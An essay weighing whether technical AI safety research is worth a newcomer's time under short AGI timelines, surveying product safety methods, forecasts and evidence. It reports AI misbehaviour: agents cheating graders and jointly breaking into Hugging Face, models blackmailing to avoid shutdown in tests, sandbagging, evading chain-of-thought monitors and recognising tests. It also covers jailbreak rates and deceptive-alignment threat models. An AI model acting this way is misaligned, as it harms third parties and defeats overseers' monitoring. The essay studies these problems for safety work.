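# Is technical AI safety research worth a person's time if frontier labs may reach AGI first with only product safety?

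## The doubt about safety research, stated as an argument

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, how to understand those systems and how to test them. Most people who enter the field are software engineers or students of a quantitative subject. Someone with that background who worries about where AI is heading could spend the next several years learning and then doing this research. But a handful of companies are trying to build AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Some forecasters think these companies could succeed within a few years, and the companies may do so using only the safety methods they already apply to their products. The newcomer could finish training after that AI has been built.

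Some people who face this choice reason this way. In *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025), a blogger at the start of a career doubted they could contribute anything meaningful within six years, and added that the field did not seem short of early-career people anyway. In *Uncertainty mapping March 2025* (2025), an anonymous writer expected to need three to four years to gain the necessary knowledge and standing, feared that "it may be too late" by then, and gave more time to music and friends without entirely dropping the plan. These two personal pages are not evidence about when AGI will arrive, but their reasoning is clear enough to write out as an argument.

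### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer would come close. Forecasters use stricter and looser definitions, which explains some of their disagreement about dates. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

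80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review from a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, places technical safety research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, researchers experiment on current models to check whether they have dangerous capabilities, as the nonprofit METR did with GPT-4, or to study how to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe. At the theoretical end, they prove theorems about systems that do not exist yet, or look for ways to make a model's answers match its internal knowledge. The term excludes policy work and public advocacy, which address the same dangers by other means.

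Product safety is the training, filters, tests and monitoring that make a current model acceptable to customers and regulators. Examples include filters that block requests for a nerve-agent recipe, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the answers they preferred. A research result becomes product safety once a lab builds it into what it sells. For example, 80,000 Hours' 2025 problem profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists training on human feedback among the technical approaches to safety, and notes that developers use it on most frontier models.

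Superintelligence alignment means methods that would keep a system safe even when it is far more capable than the people overseeing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Suppose a model like that gives its overseers a design for its successor that none of them can follow. Rating the answer by hand no longer helps, so they need some other way to decide whether to build it. A forum post from March 2026, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, argues that getting today's models to do roughly what people ask is a different problem from making it safe to build something strongly superhuman, and that progress on the first need not be progress on the second. Some commenters disagreed, and one asked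 for evidence that present methods would fail to carry over to more capable models.

The cut-off date is the last date on which a research result can still change the systems that decide the outcome. If a lab puts an AI system in charge of designing its successors in January, and by February nobody at the lab can follow or reverse what it does, a better training method that appears in March comes too late to help. The cut-off date in this example was in January or February, even if no one would have called the system AGI before the summer.

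### The premises

With these terms the doubt comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier labs may build AGI within a few years.
2. When they do, they will rely on product safety.
3. A newcomer needs years to produce results that labs use.
4. Therefore the newcomer's work will not affect the outcome.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because premise 1 contains only a "may" while the conclusion contains a "will not". If AGI takes fifteen years, a newcomer who needs four years to become useful has eleven left to contribute. The premises show only that the work will not matter if AGI comes soon, so how much this should discourage anyone depends on how likely that is.

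The argument also depends on the assumption, which people tend to leave out, that safety research must be finished before AGI arrives to be useful. The deadline could come earlier, because a lab could lose the ability to correct its systems somewhat before they match people at everything. It could also come later, if the first AGI is weak enough, and its makers careful enough, that the decisive systems are still years away. Carlsmith puts a good deal of hope in this second possibility, in which AI systems that fall short of full superintelligence can already help people make the next generation safe. Research finished after AGI could then still be useful.

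Premise 2 could be true for two reasons. Labs might rely on product safety because nothing better exists, which would be a reason to choose a career in safety research and try to invent something better. Or better methods might exist that labs do not want to spend the resources to use, in which case another invention is unlikely to help. Neither reason implies that product safety would fail.

The "years" in premise 3 can vary widely. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into the field from other quantitative work in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years to build the skills. It then takes more time for a lab to adopt their results.

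### Three ways for the research to fail to matter

The first possibility is that nobody needed the research. 80,000 Hours describes an optimistic version of this view, in which developers must solve power-seeking to have anything to sell, because no one would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours does not find this convincing, because a system good at hiding its goals could pass for a harmless product until after its release. But if the optimists are right, things go well regardless, and an extra safety researcher adds little.

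Safety research on superintelligence would also be unnecessary if nobody built it. Carlsmith calls this "avoiding" the alignment problem and thinks it should remain an option. People might get most of the benefits from narrower systems, or from AI only somewhat better than humans, though more slowly and at greater expense. In all these cases, little is lost except the years the researcher could have spent on another cause.

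Research can also come too late. A good method may appear only after the cut-off date. Carlsmith describes a less obvious case, in which someone solves the problem, meaning they have safe access to a superintelligence's main benefits, but disaster still follows. A rogue AI may already be loose, or the careful developer could have too little power relative to the reckless ones.

Or the research may be ready in time and the labs may ignore it. According to the career review, any practically helpful solution must leave the system useful and economically competitive with less safe systems. Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the additional time and other resources that safety requires. If a monitor catches nearly every attempt at sabotage but doubles the price of running the model, a lab with a month's lead over its nearest rival might well choose not to use it. On Carlsmith's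 account, the tax only has to be low enough for developers to avoid losing control, given the competition that actually exists.

A researcher has some influence over two of these three, through choosing problems that could yield results quickly and preferring methods that cost little to run. Nobody can choose the third, which is whether product safety turns out to be enough.

(Research can of course also fail by finding nothing. 80,000 Hours lists this among the drawbacks of the career, and rightly. But it would be a drawback even if AGI were fifty years away, so it is not part of this doubt.)

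The value of the research lies in the cases that remain, where product safety falls short, the result is ready before the cut-off date and a lab uses it. Written as a probability:

P(a useful result matters) = P(product safety falls short) × P(the result is in time, if product safety falls short) × P(a lab uses it, if both of these hold)

If each factor were one half, a number chosen only for illustration, the product would be one eighth. That is much less than one but still significant, particularly if the outcome in question is a catastrophe. The conclusion "will not affect the outcome" requires at least one factor to be close to zero, and none of the three premises implies that.

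The doubt does have some force here, because the factors are not independent. A lab in a hard race is likely to reach AGI sooner, do less about safety, and be less willing to adopt someone else's safety method. So the research may be most likely to arrive late or go unused in the situations that most need it. Anyone who estimates the second and third factors from an average lab in an average year will get a number that is too high.

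### The original case for the career, and the size of the field

The case for going into safety research took shape when AGI looked further away. 80,000 Hours described the problem in its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, and posted the first version of its career review in 2023. Both are now dated, but many people in the field probably encountered the argument in this form.

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for working on safety research. The danger was large, since misaligned AI systems could threaten civilisation as a whole. The problem was also neglected. The 2022 profile estimated that the world had spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, compared with billions on making AI more capable, and the 2023 review estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical approaches. Finally, the problem seemed "moderately tractable", although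 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain about that. It concluded that, for someone with the right fit, the career "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do".

The 2023 review discussed timing mainly in its advice on whether to do a PhD, which takes four to six years. It described it as plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s, which was a reason to hurry, all else equal. But it also gave reasons not to worry too much about the delay. Differences in personal fit probably mattered more, and uncertainty about the dates reduced the expected harm from waiting. PhD students can also do useful research along the way, and can drop out if the evidence changes.

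These answers were sensible for someone with perhaps fifteen years to work with. They are weaker now that 80,000 Hours, in its 2025 profile, thinks powerful AI systems might arrive before 2030. A student who starts a six-year PhD in the autumn of 2026 finishes in 2032. The points about dropping out and doing useful work during the degree still hold, but the delay is no longer minor.

Meanwhile, the argument about the danger now relies more on empirical evidence. Zershaaneh explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power* that the 2022 article made a mostly theoretical case, and that its replacement brings together recent empirical findings.

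The claim of neglect has held up less well. Even the starting figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The career review gives about 300 people doing *technical* work in 2022, while *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives about 300 in total, around two-thirds of them technical, or about 200. Both figures fall well within the 90% confidence range in a footnote to the review, which is 76 to 536 full-time equivalents for technical work.

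80,000 Hours cites a later count, from a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work. It considers the total a likely undercount because the analysis included only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. Its own estimate is that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, not all of them concerned with AI systems that seek power. Because that estimate is rougher and does not separate technical work from policy, 600 is the best figure available for technical research in 2025, though it is probably too low.

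The field has at least doubled since 2022, so one more person is a smaller share of it than before. It is still tiny by most standards. 80,000 Hours points out that a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

However, even a small field may have little room for a beginner if it is short of senior people. The career review says that a shortage of managers makes jobs in the field hard to get. The blogger in *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* drew a similar lesson from a report by MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, on the kinds of people safety organisations need.

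The number of researchers also varies widely by topic. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* estimates that somewhere in the middle tens of people worldwide work on the main obstacles to aligning a superintelligence. This is one writer's guess, and it depends on that writer's view of what the main obstacles are. A researcher at a frontier lab would probably count more people. But if the estimate is roughly right, someone who thinks the field is full should say which part they mean.

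## Whether product safety would be enough for AGI

Product safety consists mainly of five methods: training on feedback, written principles of behaviour, misuse classifiers, tests before release, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. All five work to some degree on current models, but they assume that people can judge what a model does, or that it behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and both assumptions could fail with AGI.

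### What each method relies on

Training on feedback relies on a scorer, either a person or another AI model, that can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this should not be hard while the model is less capable than its overseers, because a person can read the transcript and see what went wrong. Once the model is more capable, no person may be able to do this, and an AI scorer helps only if somebody has good reason to trust it.

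Scorers already miss some cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) told to recreate a software package. The agent broke into the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of cheating.

Written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, describe how a model should behave in general. The lab trains the model on many examples of these principles in use and hopes that the judgement carries over to situations nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model it released that September, includes a test of this by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where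 internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

So a specific rule worked much better than general judgement, which is awkward, because nobody can write a specific rule for every situation an AGI might meet. In the runs AISI examined most closely, Astra's reasoning always considered the limits of the task, and Astra still often overstepped them. (It also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it may have behaved differently with a real target. AISI was still looking into this.)

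Misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, depend on someone having identified in advance what dangerous content looks like. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, reported that universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, reached 100% success on frontier models within a week of testing. Models have since become more resistant to some attacks. On a benchmark of attacks using instructions hidden in web pages or documents, OpenAI reports a success rate over 15 attempts of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against its successor, Astra. But even a perfect misuse filter would do little about a model that causes harm while working on a harmless request.

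Testing a model before release is reliable only if the model acts the same way in use as it did in the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

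Labs can sometimes reduce this problem. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After they removed it, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Labs can't count on this working every time, since a more capable model has more ways to notice that a situation is artificial.

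The last method depends on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A second model reads this text and flags signs of trouble. This works if the first model must write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks and does not adjust the text for its reader. Both conditions held less well with Astra. AISI found that the model could solve maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing any reasoning, which Transformer describes as an order of magnitude beyond Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote and, when researchers told it to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

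Most of these results come from tests where researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so difficult misbehaviour probably still leaves a readable trace. A monitor that sees only actions can catch a model that deletes a database, but it is less reliable at distinguishing deliberately bad safety research from honest mistakes, which matters a lot if labs intend to use AI for safety research. OpenAI says that if future generations become harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misalignment.

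### Plex's distinction and its critics

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, whose author writes as plex, offers a general reason why methods like these might stop working. Ordinary experiments rest on basic, unstated assumptions. They assume that the researcher can repeat the experiment if the theory was wrong, and that the thing under study does not know about the researcher and fake the data, or produce results designed to persuade. A superhuman agent that understands its situation could violate all of these assumptions. Product methods have so far succeeded in experiments where the assumptions mostly held.

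Plex also explains why the easier problem gets most of the attention. It suits the skills that labs already have, gives quick feedback, makes products more useful and is easier for funders to judge. These reasons are innocent, but they mean that there would be a lot of visible progress on "alignment" even if the harder problem were getting no closer to a solution.

Plex had written that a system is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards and sets them to dangerous research. One commenter called this standard a strawman and gave the example of a well-meaning model in a sealed environment whose users say they need a jailbreak to study defences. Refusing in all such cases seemed to the commenter a strange definition of good behaviour. The commenter also suggested that if a model holds to its constitution, each successor might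 hold those convictions more deeply.

Another commenter argued that the model's guardrails need not be the only protection. Governments could watch for dangerous AI projects, as they do with nuclear weapons, and how robust a model must be depends on society's other safeguards. A third pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse or redirect people when appropriate, which already goes beyond doing what the customer asks.

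The surveillance argument seems the strongest because it lowers the technical standard without assuming anything about how models generalise. The hope that convictions deepen is weaker because nobody in the discussion explained how this would happen. Plex also conceded not having explained why each current method would fail on very capable models, so the post does not show that product safety will fail.

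One commenter proposed two terms that plex agreed were more precise. Alignment is "local" if it holds within a known range of conditions. It is "asymptotic" if there is reason to be confident that uncertainty about the system's alignment falls as the system does more work.

### Hubinger's argument and Olah's graph

Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, and thinks he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. But he is worried about future models, and uses a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to explain why.

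Olah's graph compares the possible difficulty of alignment to that of famous problems, and shows how likely different camps think each level is. At the easy end, alignment is trivial or about as hard as inventing the steam engine. The next levels are the Apollo programme and then P versus NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a later essay on the same question, also discusses an "Impossible" level.

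Hubinger thinks that if labs only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects labs to succeed. But he thinks it's still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, because labs have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. When models misbehaved, they usually wrote their reasons in the chain of thought, and researchers could reproduce the behaviour in invented scenarios.

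At the beginning of 2024, he had estimated the probability of three routes to catastrophe. He put the chance that training on text alone would produce a dangerously misaligned model at 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, would bring out a misaligned character from among the many that a model learns to imitate. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks.

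The third route begins with labs training models on tasks like running a business for years, because companies would pay a lot for a system that could do this. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence, which help with almost any long-term goal. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues its own goals. That agent has a reason to appear aligned, because training would otherwise change its goals. Once it behaves well for this reason, it scores well whatever its goals are, so further training on results no longer corrects them.

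The final step would defeat product safety, because the model would do well under every method that scores behaviour. But the argument holds only if every step does, and in November 2025 Hubinger thought labs had not yet done much training of the relevant kind. He also estimated that this route would more likely than not avoid catastrophe. The argument is a reason to take failure seriously, but it is far from enough to predict failure.

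### The case for product methods

Leike, who works at the same company, makes the best case on the other side. Early in 2025 he was nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on software tests and lying, and most were willing to blackmail people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says did not age well. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour while another model judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period.

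The fixes were also fairly simple. Anthropic dealt with blackmail-type behaviour by adding example data, training prompts and data for the scoring model. The rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote. If the problem were of Apollo difficulty, we might have expected this behaviour to be harder to fix.

Nobody would buy the power-seeking house-cleaning robot, and this commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Gleave mentions that some models became so sycophantic, or prone to flattering their users, that companies had to withdraw them.

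However, customers can only punish labs for problems they notice, and 80,000 Hours worries about AI goals that are well hidden. Customers also never see the models that a lab uses only internally. And new models have not always been an improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

Leike accepts that present successes come "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He also says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on tasks with no clear right answer, despite working on them for much of the year. He is optimistic because he thinks people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still check its work because it would be at human level, and since models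 improve in small steps, safeguards could improve alongside them.

In Leike's plan, people take their last step while a mistake can still be corrected, and leave the later steps to automated researchers they already trust. This responds to the claim that the last step allows no retries because a superintelligence may prevent people from fixing a fault that a lab could fix in a weak model after release.

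Whether that works depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. If each model builds its successor, each handover has a 1% chance of losing the safety properties, and no one can restore them afterwards, the chance that they survive 50 handovers is 0.99^50, or about 61%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every time, the total never reaches 2%, however many handovers follow. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why both sides can look at the same good model and disagree. Leike's results show that the risk at the current step is low. They are weaker evidence about whether it shrinks afterwards, which is what "asymptotic" alignment requires.

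### The Hugging Face incident

Retrying also helps only if somebody notices that the first attempt failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

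METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the codes by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in July, that the agents simply wanted the answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

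Many of the tasks were impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI identifies four of the models' behaviours as causes: cheating for reward, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting other agents' goals. It found that the cheating and the communication increased during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

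An optimist can reasonably reply that product safety did not fail here, because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its chain-of-thought monitors were not running either, and it says they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own figures, produced after the event, but they are plausible, since many agents had written openly that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, and some refused to take part.

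Besides, the main model was never a product. OpenAI had built it for internal research, and a lab's most capable system will often be one that no customer has used. If the first AGI is such a system, the lab may not have applied product safety to it at all.

The human response is just as worrying. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, those leading the response did not understand the cause. They rebuilt the affected service and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. This happened even though the agents' reasoning was readable and their behaviour was, in places, blatant.

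The incident is also relevant to Hubinger's third route. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the resource-gathering he expected from training on long tasks, although here the aim was only to pass a test. METR did find attempts at concealment, with small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The exact figures deserve some caution because its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they warn are often unreliable, to read the material.

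OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its training and tightened its controls. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. Astra, released less than two months later, is the first evidence of whether OpenAI's fixes did so.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is better aligned

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the July attack.

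| Result in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes in realistic office tasks, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks with the confirmation policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on a planted target outside the assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obedience to improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
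| Serious misalignment flags in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% is for models without the policy on when to ask the user for approval. Users get that policy by default, and with it the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, which is still a large improvement. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so none of these rates describes everyday use.

The planted target is the closest test to the July incident. OpenAI designed this test after the incident and says it did not build training environments to imitate it, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. It built the test of warnings after Astra's training ended. This is some evidence that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, as Leike would predict, but it does not show that the behaviour would carry over to a much more capable model.

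The coding result is harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But it identified misalignment by judging the model's chain of thought, and it also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to OpenAI detecting less of the misalignment. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test more often, in 9.6% of these runs compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding cases where either model mentioned this. That partly addresses the concern about test awareness, but OpenAI could not exclude cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

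This problem affects the office results less, because they are counts of what the model did. Apollo also counted actions in its test of honesty. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. So Astra probably really does behave better than Sol in most of the situations people have tested. But if Astra or a successor were misaligned in some way these tests missed, OpenAI would probably now find it harder to detect.

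The probability that product safety would fall short for AGI is uncomfortably uncertain. Simple fixes keep working, so it is hard to argue that the probability is near one. But it is also hard to argue that it is near zero, because models' reasoning is becoming unreadable, models increasingly recognize tests, and one lab overlooked six weeks of warnings.

### What follows for a researcher

If product safety is enough for AGI, new methods would add little, and applying existing ones throughout the labs would be much more useful. The July incident suggests that a fair amount of this unglamorous work remains. Somebody has to put monitors on every internal run, decide who can stop an experiment, and build training tasks that reward an agent for giving up when success is impossible. A software or security engineer could contribute without first becoming an alignment theorist.

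The case for research is strongest if product safety is nearly enough, because even a modest result could then matter. The remaining gaps are fairly specific, and researchers can study them on existing models. OpenAI is looking for alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Labs also need tests that models do not recognise as tests, and ways to supervise work that has no clear right answer. Hubinger adds control, which means making it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage research. He regards this as a second line of defence that gives people longer to get useful work from AI systems.

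If product safety fails badly, the value of one person's research depends on how hard the remaining problem is. If it is as hard as the Apollo program, the field would need a great deal of work on understanding what happens inside models and predicting how training generalises, and a newcomer would contribute a small part of that work. If it is as hard as P versus NP, nobody should expect a solution by a deadline. The most useful result might then be convincing evidence that the problem is this hard, because companies and governments are unlikely to hold back because of a theoretical argument.

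Hubinger's "model organisms" could help in several of these situations. These are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, so that they know what a detection method should find. Researchers can use them to expose a weak monitor, test whether a training fix reaches the underlying cause, or demonstrate a danger to people who doubt it. That makes them a sensible place to start for someone who cannot tell how hard alignment is.

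## When AGI may arrive and how soon a newcomer can contribute

Research on the gaps in product safety helps only if labs start using it before the cut-off date. For someone who starts today, the lag is the sum of two delays. Entry time is how long the person takes to produce useful research after deciding to work on safety, and adoption time is how long labs then take to use that research on a frontier model.

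Forecasts made in 2026 for AGI or its forerunners range from 2027 to 2050. The time a newcomer needs to contribute also varies, from about a year for an experienced engineer who joins a lab to about ten years for a student who finishes a doctorate and then waits for labs to adopt the results.

### The forecasts and the events they define

The AI Futures Project is a small group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) focuses on the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had just moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is well short of AGI, because a company could have one and still need people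 to decide which experiments are worth running.

By November the group was focusing on two more demanding events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group thinks this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

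The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This target shows what OpenAI is trying to do, but it is not a forecast. Companies miss targets, and they have reasons to announce ambitious ones.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two relevant questions. The first, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, do well in school mathematics and learn an old Atari game. The second, on the "first general AI system", is harder because the system must also assemble a model car with robotic hands, so an AI that could do every desk job but lacked the dexterity for this would not qualify.

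*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

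| Forecaster and date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
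| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | AGI | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AGI | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

Definitions don't explain the whole spread, because forecasters also disagree about when similar systems will arrive. The institute's AGI and the AI Futures Project's white-collar AI are fairly similar, since both would do nearly all desk work better than almost anyone. Yet the experts' 80% and their conditional median together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, while the AI Futures forecasters give about the same chance or more before 2028.

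The institute ran its survey in the spring and the Metaculus figures are from July, so both predate the evidence that changed several forecasters' minds in November.

### What METR found at Anthropic

That evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and interviews with staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

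If overall progress doubled in speed, researchers would be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on how much compute a lab uses to train it and how efficiently the lab's methods use that compute. Suppose growth in compute and growth in efficiency used to contribute equally to progress. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If compute used to contribute a third of progress, the figure is two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

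Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest economic model, where the two matter equally,

rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is close to Cotra's but gives it only modest support, because people are often poor judges of their own productivity and her estimate rests on convenient assumptions.

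The factor of two is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One explanation METR considers for that lower number is that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artefact.

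Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI is causing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions on the reasonable grounds that the details could help others go faster.

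### How much the forecasts should move

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change.

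The forecasters support the new date with several simple extrapolations. One extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, and predicts a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its own research and gives late 2027. A third, based on staff reports of their own productivity, gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median fell to February 2027, but adding an estimate of slower progress in May pushed it later again.

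The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from one company or METR's estimate of that company's progress. The forecasters also say they don't know why their earlier model failed. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. A surprise this large is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to distrust the precise new date, which comes in part from the same model.

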